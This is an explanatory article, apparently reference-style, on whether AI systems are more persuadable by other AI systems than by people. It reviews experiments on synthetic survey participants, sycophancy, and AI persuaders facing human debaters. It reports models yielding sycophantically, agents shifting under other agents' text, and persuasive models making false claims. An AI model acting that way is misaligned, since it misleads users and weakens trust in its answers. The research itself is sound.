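# Whether AI Systems Are More Persuadable by Other AI Systems than by Humans

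## What it means to persuade an AI system

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chat assistants run on them, and so do AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by searching the web, writing code or sending messages. An agent reads a lot of text that its owner never wrote, including text from other AI systems, and any of it can change what the agent answers or does. Researchers therefore study language models as targets of persuasion as well as sources of it. One question is whether AI systems change their answers and actions more readily in response to other AI systems than in response to people.

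### How a message changes an answer

A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and in the process they come to store a good deal of knowledge about the world. The context is the text the model has when it answers, which can include the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, search results, and messages from other agents. *Context windows*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes the context as a "working memory", distinct from the training data.

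When someone types a question, the software around the model places it in a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The model then continues the document from where the assistant's reply should begin, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one and adds it to the document. Because the picking usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

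A message affects a model's output by being part of that document. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the official language of Austria. The question alone should produce "German". If a sentence before the question reports that, according to the latest census, Tagalog is now the most commonly spoken language in Austria, the probabilities of the possible answers change, and the model may answer "Tagalog" instead.

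Persuading a deployed model does not change its weights, which stay "frozen" while it writes, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it. Still, the effect can resemble brief training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the basic building block of these models gives the same result with the context as it would without the context but with small changes to some of the weights. Those changes exist only in the mathematics of that one computation, and the stored model stays the same.

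A message generally influences a model for as long as its text remains in the conversation. Chat software sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, so an argument from the second turn can still affect the twentieth. A new conversation starts without it. However, Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes how a model can summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary, or write notes that the software inserts into later conversations. An argument recorded in such a note can influence the model again later.

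A message from a person and a message from an AI system therefore reach the model as the same kind of input. Any difference in their effect must come from the wording, a label that names the writer, or where the software puts the message in the document.

### Persuadability

The *persuader* is the person or AI system whose message may change another's answer, rating or action. The *audience* is the person or AI system that receives the message. *Persuadability* is how much the audience's answer, rating or action changes because of the message, beyond the change that would occur without it:

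> persuadability = average change with the message − average change without it

Suppose 100 copies of a model rate a policy at 50 out of 100 on average, read an argument in its favour, and then rate it at 64. Another 100 copies read something neutral of about the same length, and their average goes from 50 to 52. The argument's effect is the first group's rise of 14 points minus the second group's rise of 2, or 12 points.

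*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to people. Participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, talk with a persuader and rate it again. The researchers then compare the change in their ratings with the change among participants who chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. This comparison is, if anything, more necessary with models, because their answers can change by chance or in response to extra text that argues for nothing. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) found one small model that changed its stated stance more often when nobody argued with it than when somebody did.

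The result can also be negative, when the audience moves away from the persuader's position. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, call this backfiring and count it separately. This is useful because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A model that moves 20 points toward the message on half the topics and 20 points away on the other half has an average shift of zero, the same as a model that doesn't move at all.

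None of this requires a view on whether models have beliefs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "beliefs" for the probabilities a model gives in reply to questions, and makes no assumption about what underlies those replies.

### Two comparisons

Two kinds of persuader and two kinds of audience make four pairings. The numbers here are invented, and each is a persuadability score on a 100-point scale.

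| Persuader | AI audience | Human audience |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12 | 3 |
| Person | 15 | 2 |

In this imaginary world, AI systems are much more persuadable than people. Reading across the rows, an AI persuader moves AI audiences 12 points and human audiences 3, while a human persuader moves AI audiences 15 points and human audiences 2. But AI systems are not more persuadable by AI systems than by humans, since the column for AI audiences shows a smaller shift from the AI persuader (12 points) than from the human one (15).

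An *audience comparison* tries the same persuader or influence on AI systems and on people, which means reading along a row. The pro-environmental messaging experiment of Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes did this. A *source comparison* gives the same AI audience messages from people and from AI systems, which means reading down the left-hand column. The claim "AI persuades AI better than it persuades people" describes only the top row, which has no human persuader, but it is easily mistaken for an answer to both comparisons.

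A source comparison can vary *authorship*, meaning who wrote the message, or the *source label*, meaning what the audience is told, truthfully or not, about who holds the view. A researcher can test the effect of the label by attributing the same paragraph to a doctor in half the runs and to a chatbot in the other half. If the researcher instead collects paragraphs from doctors and chatbots and removes the names, any difference comes from the writing.

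The human column matters even to someone who cares only about AI audiences. Suppose the left-hand column were reversed, with 15 for the AI persuader and 12 for the person. AI readers might be especially swayed by AI text, or the AI system might simply argue better, in which case it should also persuade people more than the person does. If people moved 6 points for the AI and 3 for the person, the AI persuader would lead by 3 points with both audiences, so its advantage would not be specific to AI audiences.

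Comparing audiences is difficult because people and models often start with different levels of agreement. An audience that already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this point about participants who agreed before the conversation began. A model that starts at 50 will look more persuadable than people who start at 90, possibly only because its rating has more room to rise.

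### Four ways to measure a change

The simplest way to measure persuasion is to have the system rate its agreement with a statement before and after it reads the message. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale on which 100 means complete agreement with the statement, 50 means neutrality, and 0 means complete agreement with its opposite. Ratings show small changes in agreement, and people can use the same scale.

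Other researchers count flipped answers. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), persuasion succeeds when the audience drops its original answer and adopts the persuader's. Flips are easy to count and explain, but the count misses changes in probability that don't flip the answer. For example, it would miss a message that raises the probability of "Tagalog" from 1% to 45% if "German" remains the most likely answer.

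For that reason some researchers measure the shift in the probability that the model gives an answer. They can read the probabilities from the model directly, or put the question many times and count, as Laustsen and colleagues do with ten repetitions. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) proposes a score for how far a piece of context changes the whole spread of probabilities over answers, with zero for a context that changes nothing. That score has no direction: it does not distinguish a move toward the persuader's answer from a move away. Nguyen and colleagues add the direction. They choose a target answer and compute

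> score = distance from the target without the message − distance from the target with it

In the simplest version, which treats every wrong answer as equally wrong, the score is the rise in the probability of the target answer. But the distance can also account for how close two answers are. Suppose a model is certain to rate a film 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, the persuader wants a 9, and after the message the model is certain to rate it 7. The simplest version gives a score of zero, because the probability of a 9 has not changed. If distance is the gap between ratings divided by nine, the score is 6/9 − 2/9, or about 0.44, which seems to describe the change better. Researchers can't do this directly with people, because they can't ask a person the same question ten times from the same fresh start. Comparisons between AI and human audiences therefore usually have to rely on the other measures.

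The remaining measure is what a model does. Geng and colleagues contrast a model that expresses support for veganism with one that picks a vegan restaurant. They record which software tool a model chooses for a task when each tool implies a position.

These measures can give different results for the same event. Suppose an agent that orders lunch for an office rates the statement "the office should serve only vegan food" at 30 and orders from a steakhouse. Another agent then sends it an argument about emissions. It now rates the statement at 70, and its answer when asked whether it agrees changes from no to yes, but it still orders from the steakhouse. The probability of its choosing the steakhouse may have fallen from 95% to 80%, but one order is not enough to show that.

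An agent that states a new view may not have been persuaded. Jeong and colleagues warn that a stated stance may be "surface-level compliance", in which the model just goes along with the conversation. Geng and colleagues point out that task demands and safety constraints also shape what a model does, so a real shift in its answers need not change its actions. Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. People's words and actions can differ too. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) describes online conversations in which some participants agreed to donate to charity and then gave less, or nothing. Agents can also change their view without saying so. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), agents seldom wrote that their view had changed, even where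 the measurements showed a change. There is probably no single right measure, since actions matter most for an agent that spends money and answers matter most for one that gives advice. But a model's changed answer cannot be compared with a person's donation, because only the donation is an action.

### Playing a person and acting as itself

A researcher can prompt a model with "You are a 45-year-old nurse who drives to work. How likely are you to take the bus?" and the model will answer as the nurse. The model is a *simulated participant* if the details belong to a real person and a *synthetic participant* if the researcher made them up. Both are AI audiences, but a rise in the model's rating after a message amounts to a prediction that such a nurse would change her mind. The prediction may be poor, and even a perfect one would be evidence about nurses, not about whether the same model,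 working as an office agent, would be persuaded by the same message.

A model acts "as itself", for practical purposes, when it answers in its default character, with no instruction to be somebody else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training on large amounts of text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users normally meet. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) goes further and holds that there is only role-play, with no authentic voice underneath. Even if that is right, the definition still works, because it requires only a default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies this default and how readily a prompt displaces it. One model, told that it was a researcher, described itself as a professional who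 gathers and evaluates information.

### Yielding and updating

High persuadability is not in itself a fault. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, give the example of a judge, who does the job badly if no argument can change their mind or if they side with whoever spoke last or most smoothly.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with someone's stated view at the expense of accuracy, a tendency that developers partly train into models when they reward answers that people like. The hard part is to tell it from reasonable learning, because an opinion can itself be evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives one yardstick. Say a model puts the chance of rain at 50%. By its own estimate, a certain forecaster predicts rain on 80% of the days when it rains and on 40% of the days when it stays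 dry. The forecaster now predicts rain. The chance should rise to

> (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

A model that answers 67% has updated on the evidence. One that answers 95% has given the forecaster more weight than its own estimates support, and one that answers 50% has ignored a useful source.

Atwell and colleagues use this measure and add a control for who holds the opinion. They attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party in one version of the question and to the user in another. Because the content of the opinion is the same in both versions, it cannot explain any extra movement in the user's version, which they count as sycophantic.

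Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support the model had when it made the change, rather than by whether the new answer is right, which would be simpler to check. They do this because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a bare assertion sometimes happens to be true. On this view, a model does nothing wrong when it abandons a correct answer because of a misprint in a reliable reference work, but it yields to pressure if it changes its answer because somebody insisted, even if the original answer was wrong.

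The formula for persuadability does not distinguish between responding to sound arguments and responding to mere insistence. If one model moves 12 points for a sound argument and 12 for insistence, and another moves 20 for the argument and 4 for insistence, both have a persuadability of 12 over an equal mix of such messages, even though only the second responds in a way that anyone should want.

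## The pro-environmental messaging experiment

*From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested one kind of AI persuader on an audience of people and on two audiences of language models playing people. The persuader argued for greener habits, mainly using less single-use plastic. The models' answers changed a good deal, while the people's hardly changed. This does not prove that AI systems are more persuadable by AI systems than by humans, because the experiment had no human persuader and the models were answering as imitated or invented people.

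The MIT Media Lab study appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on conversational interfaces. The researchers had posted a preprint with detailed methods and results in March under a different title, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025). The preprint's abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, while the published abstract gives 3,600. The published total fits the design of three groups of 1,200.

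### The design

The human participants were American adults recruited through CloudResearch, which supplies participants for online studies. After excluding people who were inattentive, rushed or left data incomplete, the researchers had 1,129 for most of the analyses. Each had a corresponding simulated participant, a language model answering as that person. A computer program made up the profiles of the 1,200 synthetic participants.

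All participants, human and AI, completed a survey, received a message and completed a second survey. Some read a static text. Others had a standard chat, in which the chatbot argued its case throughout and asked no personal questions. The rest had a personalised chat, in which the chatbot spent the first two rounds asking about things like age, hobbies and location. It then asked what the participant thought about climate change and what kept them from living more sustainably, and tailored its arguments to the answers. Both chats lasted up to five rounds, a limit the researchers borrowed from earlier work on conspiracy theories. The personalised chat therefore had fewer rounds for persuasion, so comparing the two chats does not isolate the effect of personalisation.

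Within each format, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four strategies. In the future-self strategy, participants pictured themselves in a sustainable future, on the theory that this makes distant consequences feel closer. The moral strategy presented sustainable living as a matter of right and wrong and a shared responsibility. The action-cue strategy gave specific instructions, on the theory that people act more readily when they know what to do and feel able to do it. In the "freestyle" strategy, the AI system chose its own approach. The three formats and four strategies made twelve combinations, with about 94 people in each.

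The researchers had picked these strategies by testing them on AI audiences. In an earlier run of 15,000 simulated interactions, they compared seven candidates and a neutral control, and kept the four most effective strategies. They dropped social norms, scientific information, and an option that let the AI system pick from the other strategies. The same run helped them design the personalised chat.

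The surveys covered nine outcomes.

| Outcome | Scale | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 0–100 | Before and after |
| Support for climate policies | 0–100 | Before and after |
| Psychological distance (how remote climate change feels in time and space) | 1–7 | Before and after |
| Self-reported single-use plastic consumption | 1–5 | Before and after |
| Intentions to live more sustainably (four questions) | 1–5 | Before and after |
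| Attitudes to sustainable consumption (the GREEN scale) | 1–7 | Before and after |
| Choices among six sustainable and six other products | Share that is sustainable | After only |
| Willingness to share climate information | Yes or no | Before and after |
| Sharing the message itself | Yes or no | After only |

The researchers class plastic consumption, intentions, consumption attitudes and product choices as behavioural measures, although participants could complete all of them within the survey. These measures consist of answers rather than actions, or at most choices with nothing at stake.

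*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* does not name the language model used for the persuader or the participants. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the same model was used for both, rerun the experiment on the same system, or compare that system with the models of late 2026.

### What moved

The researchers converted scores to fractions of each scale so that they could compare outcomes. The table gives the changes in intentions as these fractions, along with my conversions to the original five-point scale.

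| Participants | Change in intentions, as a fraction of the scale | The same in points on the 1–5 scale | Rise in climate belief beyond people's, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.007 | about 0.03 | – |
| Simulated | 0.107 | 0.43–0.54 | 7.5 |
| Synthetic | 0.187 | 0.75–0.94 | 11.1 |

The point values are given as ranges because a fraction of a 1–5 scale can be calculated from its top value, 5, or from the difference between its top and bottom values, 4. Either way, people's intentions rose by a few hundredths of a point, and the synthetic participants' intentions rose by most of a point.

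The simulated participants moved 15 times as far as the people, and the synthetic ones 27 times as far. These ratios mean little because the people barely moved. If the people had moved by 0.014, which is still trivial, both ratios would halve. The differences from the people's change, 0.10 for the simulated participants and 0.18 for the synthetic ones, are more stable measures.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why the human change was so small. If individual changes in intentions had a standard deviation of 0.2 of the scale, the standard error of the average for 1,129 people would be 0.2/√1,129, or about 0.006. The observed average of 0.007 would then be consistent with a true average of zero but not with one of 0.107.

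AI participants could still be useful if they exaggerated every effect but ranked the strategies correctly. Doudkin and colleagues expected the AI results to correlate with the human ones. To test this, they averaged the scores for each outcome under each strategy, which gave four averages for people and four for AI participants, and calculated Pearson's *r* between the two sets. Pearson's *r* is 1 when two sets of numbers have a perfect upward linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

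Each correlation is therefore calculated from four points, regardless of how many participants contributed to each point. With four points, *r* must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even an *r* of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. *r* also doesn't measure the size of the effects. It would be exactly 1 if the four strategies moved people by 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 of the scale and moved models a hundred times as much.

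The researchers calculated these correlations for scores before the message, for scores after it, and for the change between them. Only the change measures persuasion. Before the message, the strategy groups differ by chance alone, so any match between people and synthetic participants is a coincidence. Scores after the message still contain those chance differences. People changed so little that the differences between strategies in the human data are probably mostly noise, which leaves little for a model to predict.

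### The "synthetic persuasion paradox"

Doudkin and colleagues call the contrast between the AI participants and the people a "synthetic persuasion paradox". Simulated participants came closer to people than synthetic ones did, but still overestimated the effects. The researchers conclude that language models have some use for testing environmental campaigns in advance but are limited in predicting how people respond. They call for better synthetic participants and longer human trials.

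The results support that conclusion well. A charity that tested its chatbot on these synthetic participants would have expected intentions to rise by almost a fifth of the scale, but among real people they would have risen by less than a hundredth. The researchers had a similar problem, as the strategies that did best with AI participants in 15,000 trial interactions then had little effect on the public.

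Simulated participants, which used real people's data, matched the human results more closely than synthetic ones did. Taking the human change as the correct answer, the error for intentions was 0.180 with synthetic participants and 0.100 with simulated ones, a 44% reduction. For climate belief, the error fell from 11.1 points to 7.5, about a third. These results don't establish whether simulated participants do better elsewhere or how far AI systems can move people, who have changed their views considerably in some other experiments.

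### The argument for the larger claim

To get from this study to the claim that AI systems are more persuadable by AI systems than by humans, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The AI participants changed their answers because of the AI persuader's messages.
2. People who received the same persuasion changed less.
3. The AI participants' answers show how AI systems respond to persuasion.
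4. AI systems would have changed less if a person had tried to persuade them.
5. Therefore AI systems are more persuadable by AI systems than by humans.

The study's most striking result is that the people did not move, but the conclusion would follow from the other premises even if they had moved as far as the models did.

### Whether the messages caused the change

The experiment measured how answers changed with a message, but every group received one. Even the static text was an argument for using less plastic, based on one of the four strategies. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* mentions keeping the neutral control from the trial run as a baseline, but none of the twelve combinations is neutral.

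In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an animated character: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, all participants filled in a version of the GREEN scale and chose between a product with less packaging and a conventional one in each of four pairs, which gave a score from 0 to 4.

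| Condition | Change in sustainable choices (0–4) | Adjusted difference from no conversation | Change in GREEN score (1–7) | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.000 | +0.491 | +0.605 | +0.361 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.070 | +0.609 | +0.515 | +0.223 |
| Emma Watson | +0.894 | +0.480 | +0.344 | +0.136 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.937 | +0.401 | +0.293 | +0.055 |
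| Text chatbot | +0.621 | +0.002 | +0.198 | −0.046 |
| No conversation | +0.568 | – | +0.265 | – |

After adjustment for starting scores and personal characteristics, the text chatbot increased the number of sustainable choices by an estimated 0.002 compared with no conversation (95% confidence interval −0.276 to 0.279). People who used the chatbot made an average of 0.62 more sustainable choices than before, but people who talked to nobody made 0.57 more. Most of the increase among chatbot users therefore came from something other than the conversation, such as practice or answering the same kind of question twice.

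As a fraction of the scale, the rise without any conversation was 0.142, larger than the 0.107 rise in the simulated participants' intentions in the earlier study. A change of that size can therefore appear without persuasion. However, the two figures concern different outcomes and audiences, so the comparison does not show that the simulated participants' change was spurious.

Language models can change their answers without hearing an argument. Jeong and colleagues found that one small model changed its stance more often when nobody argued with it. A model playing a survey participant may also infer the purpose of the exercise. It reads a questionnaire about the environment, then a plea to help the environment, then the questionnaire again, and a changed answer is an obvious way to continue that text. Replacing the plea with a chat about cooking would have shown how much the answers drift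 on their own, but the persuasive chat would still have hinted that the answers were expected to change.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between formats and between strategies. For example, if synthetic participants' scores rose by 12 points after a chat and 10 after a static text, the chat raised scores by 2 points more than the text did, but we still wouldn't know how much of the 10 points the text caused. The synthetic participants changed much more than people did, so the messages probably caused a good part of their change, but the study can't show how much.

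### Whether people received the same persuasion

Only the static texts could be the same for everyone. In a chat, the persuader's messages depend on the replies, so a cooperative participant and a curt one have different conversations. The chats therefore give a fair comparison of how a chatbot performs with each audience, but a less fair one of how the audiences respond to a given argument, because differences in what they read may explain part of the result.

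The choice of strategies also favoured the AI audiences. Suppose seven strategies move models by 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 points, an average of 10, and move people by an average of 3. Keeping the four that work best on models raises their average effect on models to 13. If what works on models is unrelated to what works on people, the average for people should stay around 3, so the gap grows from 7 points to about 10 even though neither audience has changed. Choosing strategies through a trial run with people might have narrowed the gap. If the two audiences respond to the same strategies, the selection would have made the messages more persuasive to both, but the human results show little sign of that.

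The medium also matters. In the 2026 experiment, a typed chat did not increase the number of sustainable choices people made compared with no chat, while each spoken character added between 0.40 and 0.61 of a choice. The comparison between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot is the most informative, because Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave both an ordinary identity and the same facts. People made 0.398 more sustainable choices after talking to the woman than after typing to the chatbot, but the design cannot separate the effect of her face from that of her voice or of speaking instead of typing. None of the conversations changed how much people pledged to donate or how willing they were to share climate information. Text may be a weak medium for persuading people, so a comparison restricted to text may understate how persuadable they are by AI.

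Differences in starting scores are harder to remove than they look. Doudkin and colleagues used a regression of this form:

> final score = constant + *b* × starting score + effect of strategy + effect of participant type + error

The adjusted comparison leaves the differences in starting scores in place. The researchers put each group's own average starting score into the formula, rather than the same score for every group, which is the usual way to estimate where each would have ended if all had started level. Because the formula has a separate term for each type of participant, the result, averaged over the strategies, is essentially each type's actual average final score. The plain before-and-after changes avoid this problem, but they still favour whichever audience had more room to rise.

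### Whether the answers were the models' own

The AI participants were in effect predicting people's answers, so a rise that is too large means they misjudged people. Similarly, a marketing manager who overestimates how many shoppers an advert will win over is not necessarily easy to win over with adverts.

The exaggerated changes may still partly reflect how the model responds to persuasion in its default character. A model given only a few facts about its character has to fill in the rest, and it may do so with the agreeable habits of a chat assistant. Giving the same messages to the same model with no character to play would test this directly, but this experiment did not do that.

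Simulated participants' intentions moved only 57% as far as those of synthetic participants, which suggests that the role itself matters. If the researchers used the same model for both groups, the difference must come from the character descriptions or the starting scores that came with them. An estimate of AI persuadability from this experiment therefore depends at least partly on the characters the model was given.

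The number of participants can also mislead here. If one model played all 1,129 simulated participants, the answers came from a single system given 1,129 descriptions, whereas a survey of that size would sample 1,129 different people. Using many descriptions gives a precise average for that model and that way of writing prompts, but it provides no evidence about other models.

The oddest result is that simulated participants changed their reports of past single-use plastic use, although a five-round chat cannot alter what someone has already bought. The direction of the change is hard to interpret. The preprint defines the item as a measure of plastic consumption, which suggests that a lower score means less plastic, but it also describes a fall in the score as lower pro-environmental behaviour, which suggests the reverse. The simulated participants may have made their past greener after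 the chat, or they may have admitted to using more plastic than before, perhaps as people do when they learn that a familiar item counts. Either way, only the model's account of its character changed. The later study used a clearer measure, the number of single-use plastic purchases over the past month, on which people reported about 27.5 at the start.

The rise in climate belief also has two possible explanations. A model playing a sceptic might be depicting someone who responds sensibly to evidence, or it might be going along with whatever the chatbot argued for. Because the science of climate change is well established, either would raise belief. The experiment had no persuader arguing for a false or weakly supported position, so its results cannot distinguish between the two.

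### The missing human persuader

No human tried to persuade the AI participants, so the study contains no evidence that AI systems would have changed less for a human. The AI participants' intentions rose by 0.187 of the scale with the AI persuader. The study's results are compatible with human campaigners producing a rise of 0.05 in the same chats, which would make the AI persuader far more effective, or a rise of 0.30, which would make AI systems more persuadable by humans.

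Without the model names, readers can't tell whether the same model wrote the arguments and played the audience. If it did, its arguments may have suited that audience in ways that a person's or another model's would not. A large effect could then come from this match, and would not carry over to AI persuaders in general.

Adding human persuaders would be fairly simple. To test the effect of authorship, people could replace the chatbot in half of the chats, using the same strategies and facts over the same five rounds, with the AI participants given no information about who was writing. To test the effect of the source label, researchers could tell some AI participants that a person was writing and others that an AI system was. A group that chatted about something neutral would show how much participants change without a persuasive message. The experiment would also need to include a model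 answering in its default character, since otherwise it would only show whose arguments a model predicts people will find convincing.

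## How far AI systems persuade people

Doudkin and colleagues found that people's intentions to live more sustainably hardly changed after an AI system argued for it, which is unusual. In larger experiments, mostly about politics, conversations of 10 or 15 minutes with a language model have moved people's ratings by around 10 points out of 100. The size of the gap between AI and human audiences therefore depends on which human result is used for comparison.

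### AI persuaders against skilled people

The hardest tests of AI persuaders so far are four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a partner, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

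The researchers tried to make the human side competitive. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals, and the best performers in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

The table gives effects in points out of 100, compared with a neutral chat.

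| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

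The AI persuaders' effect was about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their average effect was one point higher with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

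The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

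Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants in the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a new donation decision after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. Still, a change in ratings that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

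In these results, AI persuaders lead human persuaders by roughly 4 to 8 points when the audience is people. That lead is the baseline for comparing the two sources when the audience is an AI system.

### More information, faster

An AI persuader's typical message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI persuader that had to write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. The unrestricted AI in the same experiment was 4.1 points ahead of the coached debaters, but the estimated difference between the restricted AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

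This is good evidence that the advantage depends on output, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A long message might persuade because it contains more reasons, and a quick one because it leaves the reader less time to think of objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. They counted checkable factual claims and found about 37 per conversation from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down cut its scores for strong arguments and for teaching the participant something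 by about 12 points each, but cut its scores for understanding and enjoyment by only 6 or 7.

The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters picked better claims or did something else well.

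### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The idea that information drives AI persuasion came from an earlier and much larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved people's views 9.4 points on average. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and people who instead talked with the model moved 3.6 points more. A month after the first of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

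Model size and personalisation, which people often worry about, had rather small effects on persuasion. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Personalisation meant giving the model facts about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics as well. It added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

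How developers finish a model's training mattered more than its size. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of about the same size. The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the persuading model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and that of commercial models by only about 0.6.

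Instructions also mattered. Models moved people 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some strategies well regarded in psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. Doudkin and colleagues had dropped their scientific-information strategy, so they may have tested their chatbot on the public without the approach that works best on people, except where it was free to choose its own.

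Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive options would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed, but 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

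The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models make false claims because they run short of true ones when they try to produce a great many facts. Readers are also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

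### Right answers, wrong answers and confident wording

Policy questions have no answer key, so a changed rating could mean that someone learned something or was misled. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, chatted with some quiz takers and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

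| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude improved quiz takers' scores more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers. When it argued for wrong answers, scores fell by 15.1 points, compared with 7.8 points for human persuaders. This happened even though quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might be unhelpful.

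However, the quiz takers became harder for Claude to persuade as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, while the human persuaders stayed equally persuasive. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite one such attempt, the share of questions on which they went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no comparable difference. An AI persuader's advantage in a single conversation may therefore overstate how much it could persuade someone who deals with it every day and can check the results.

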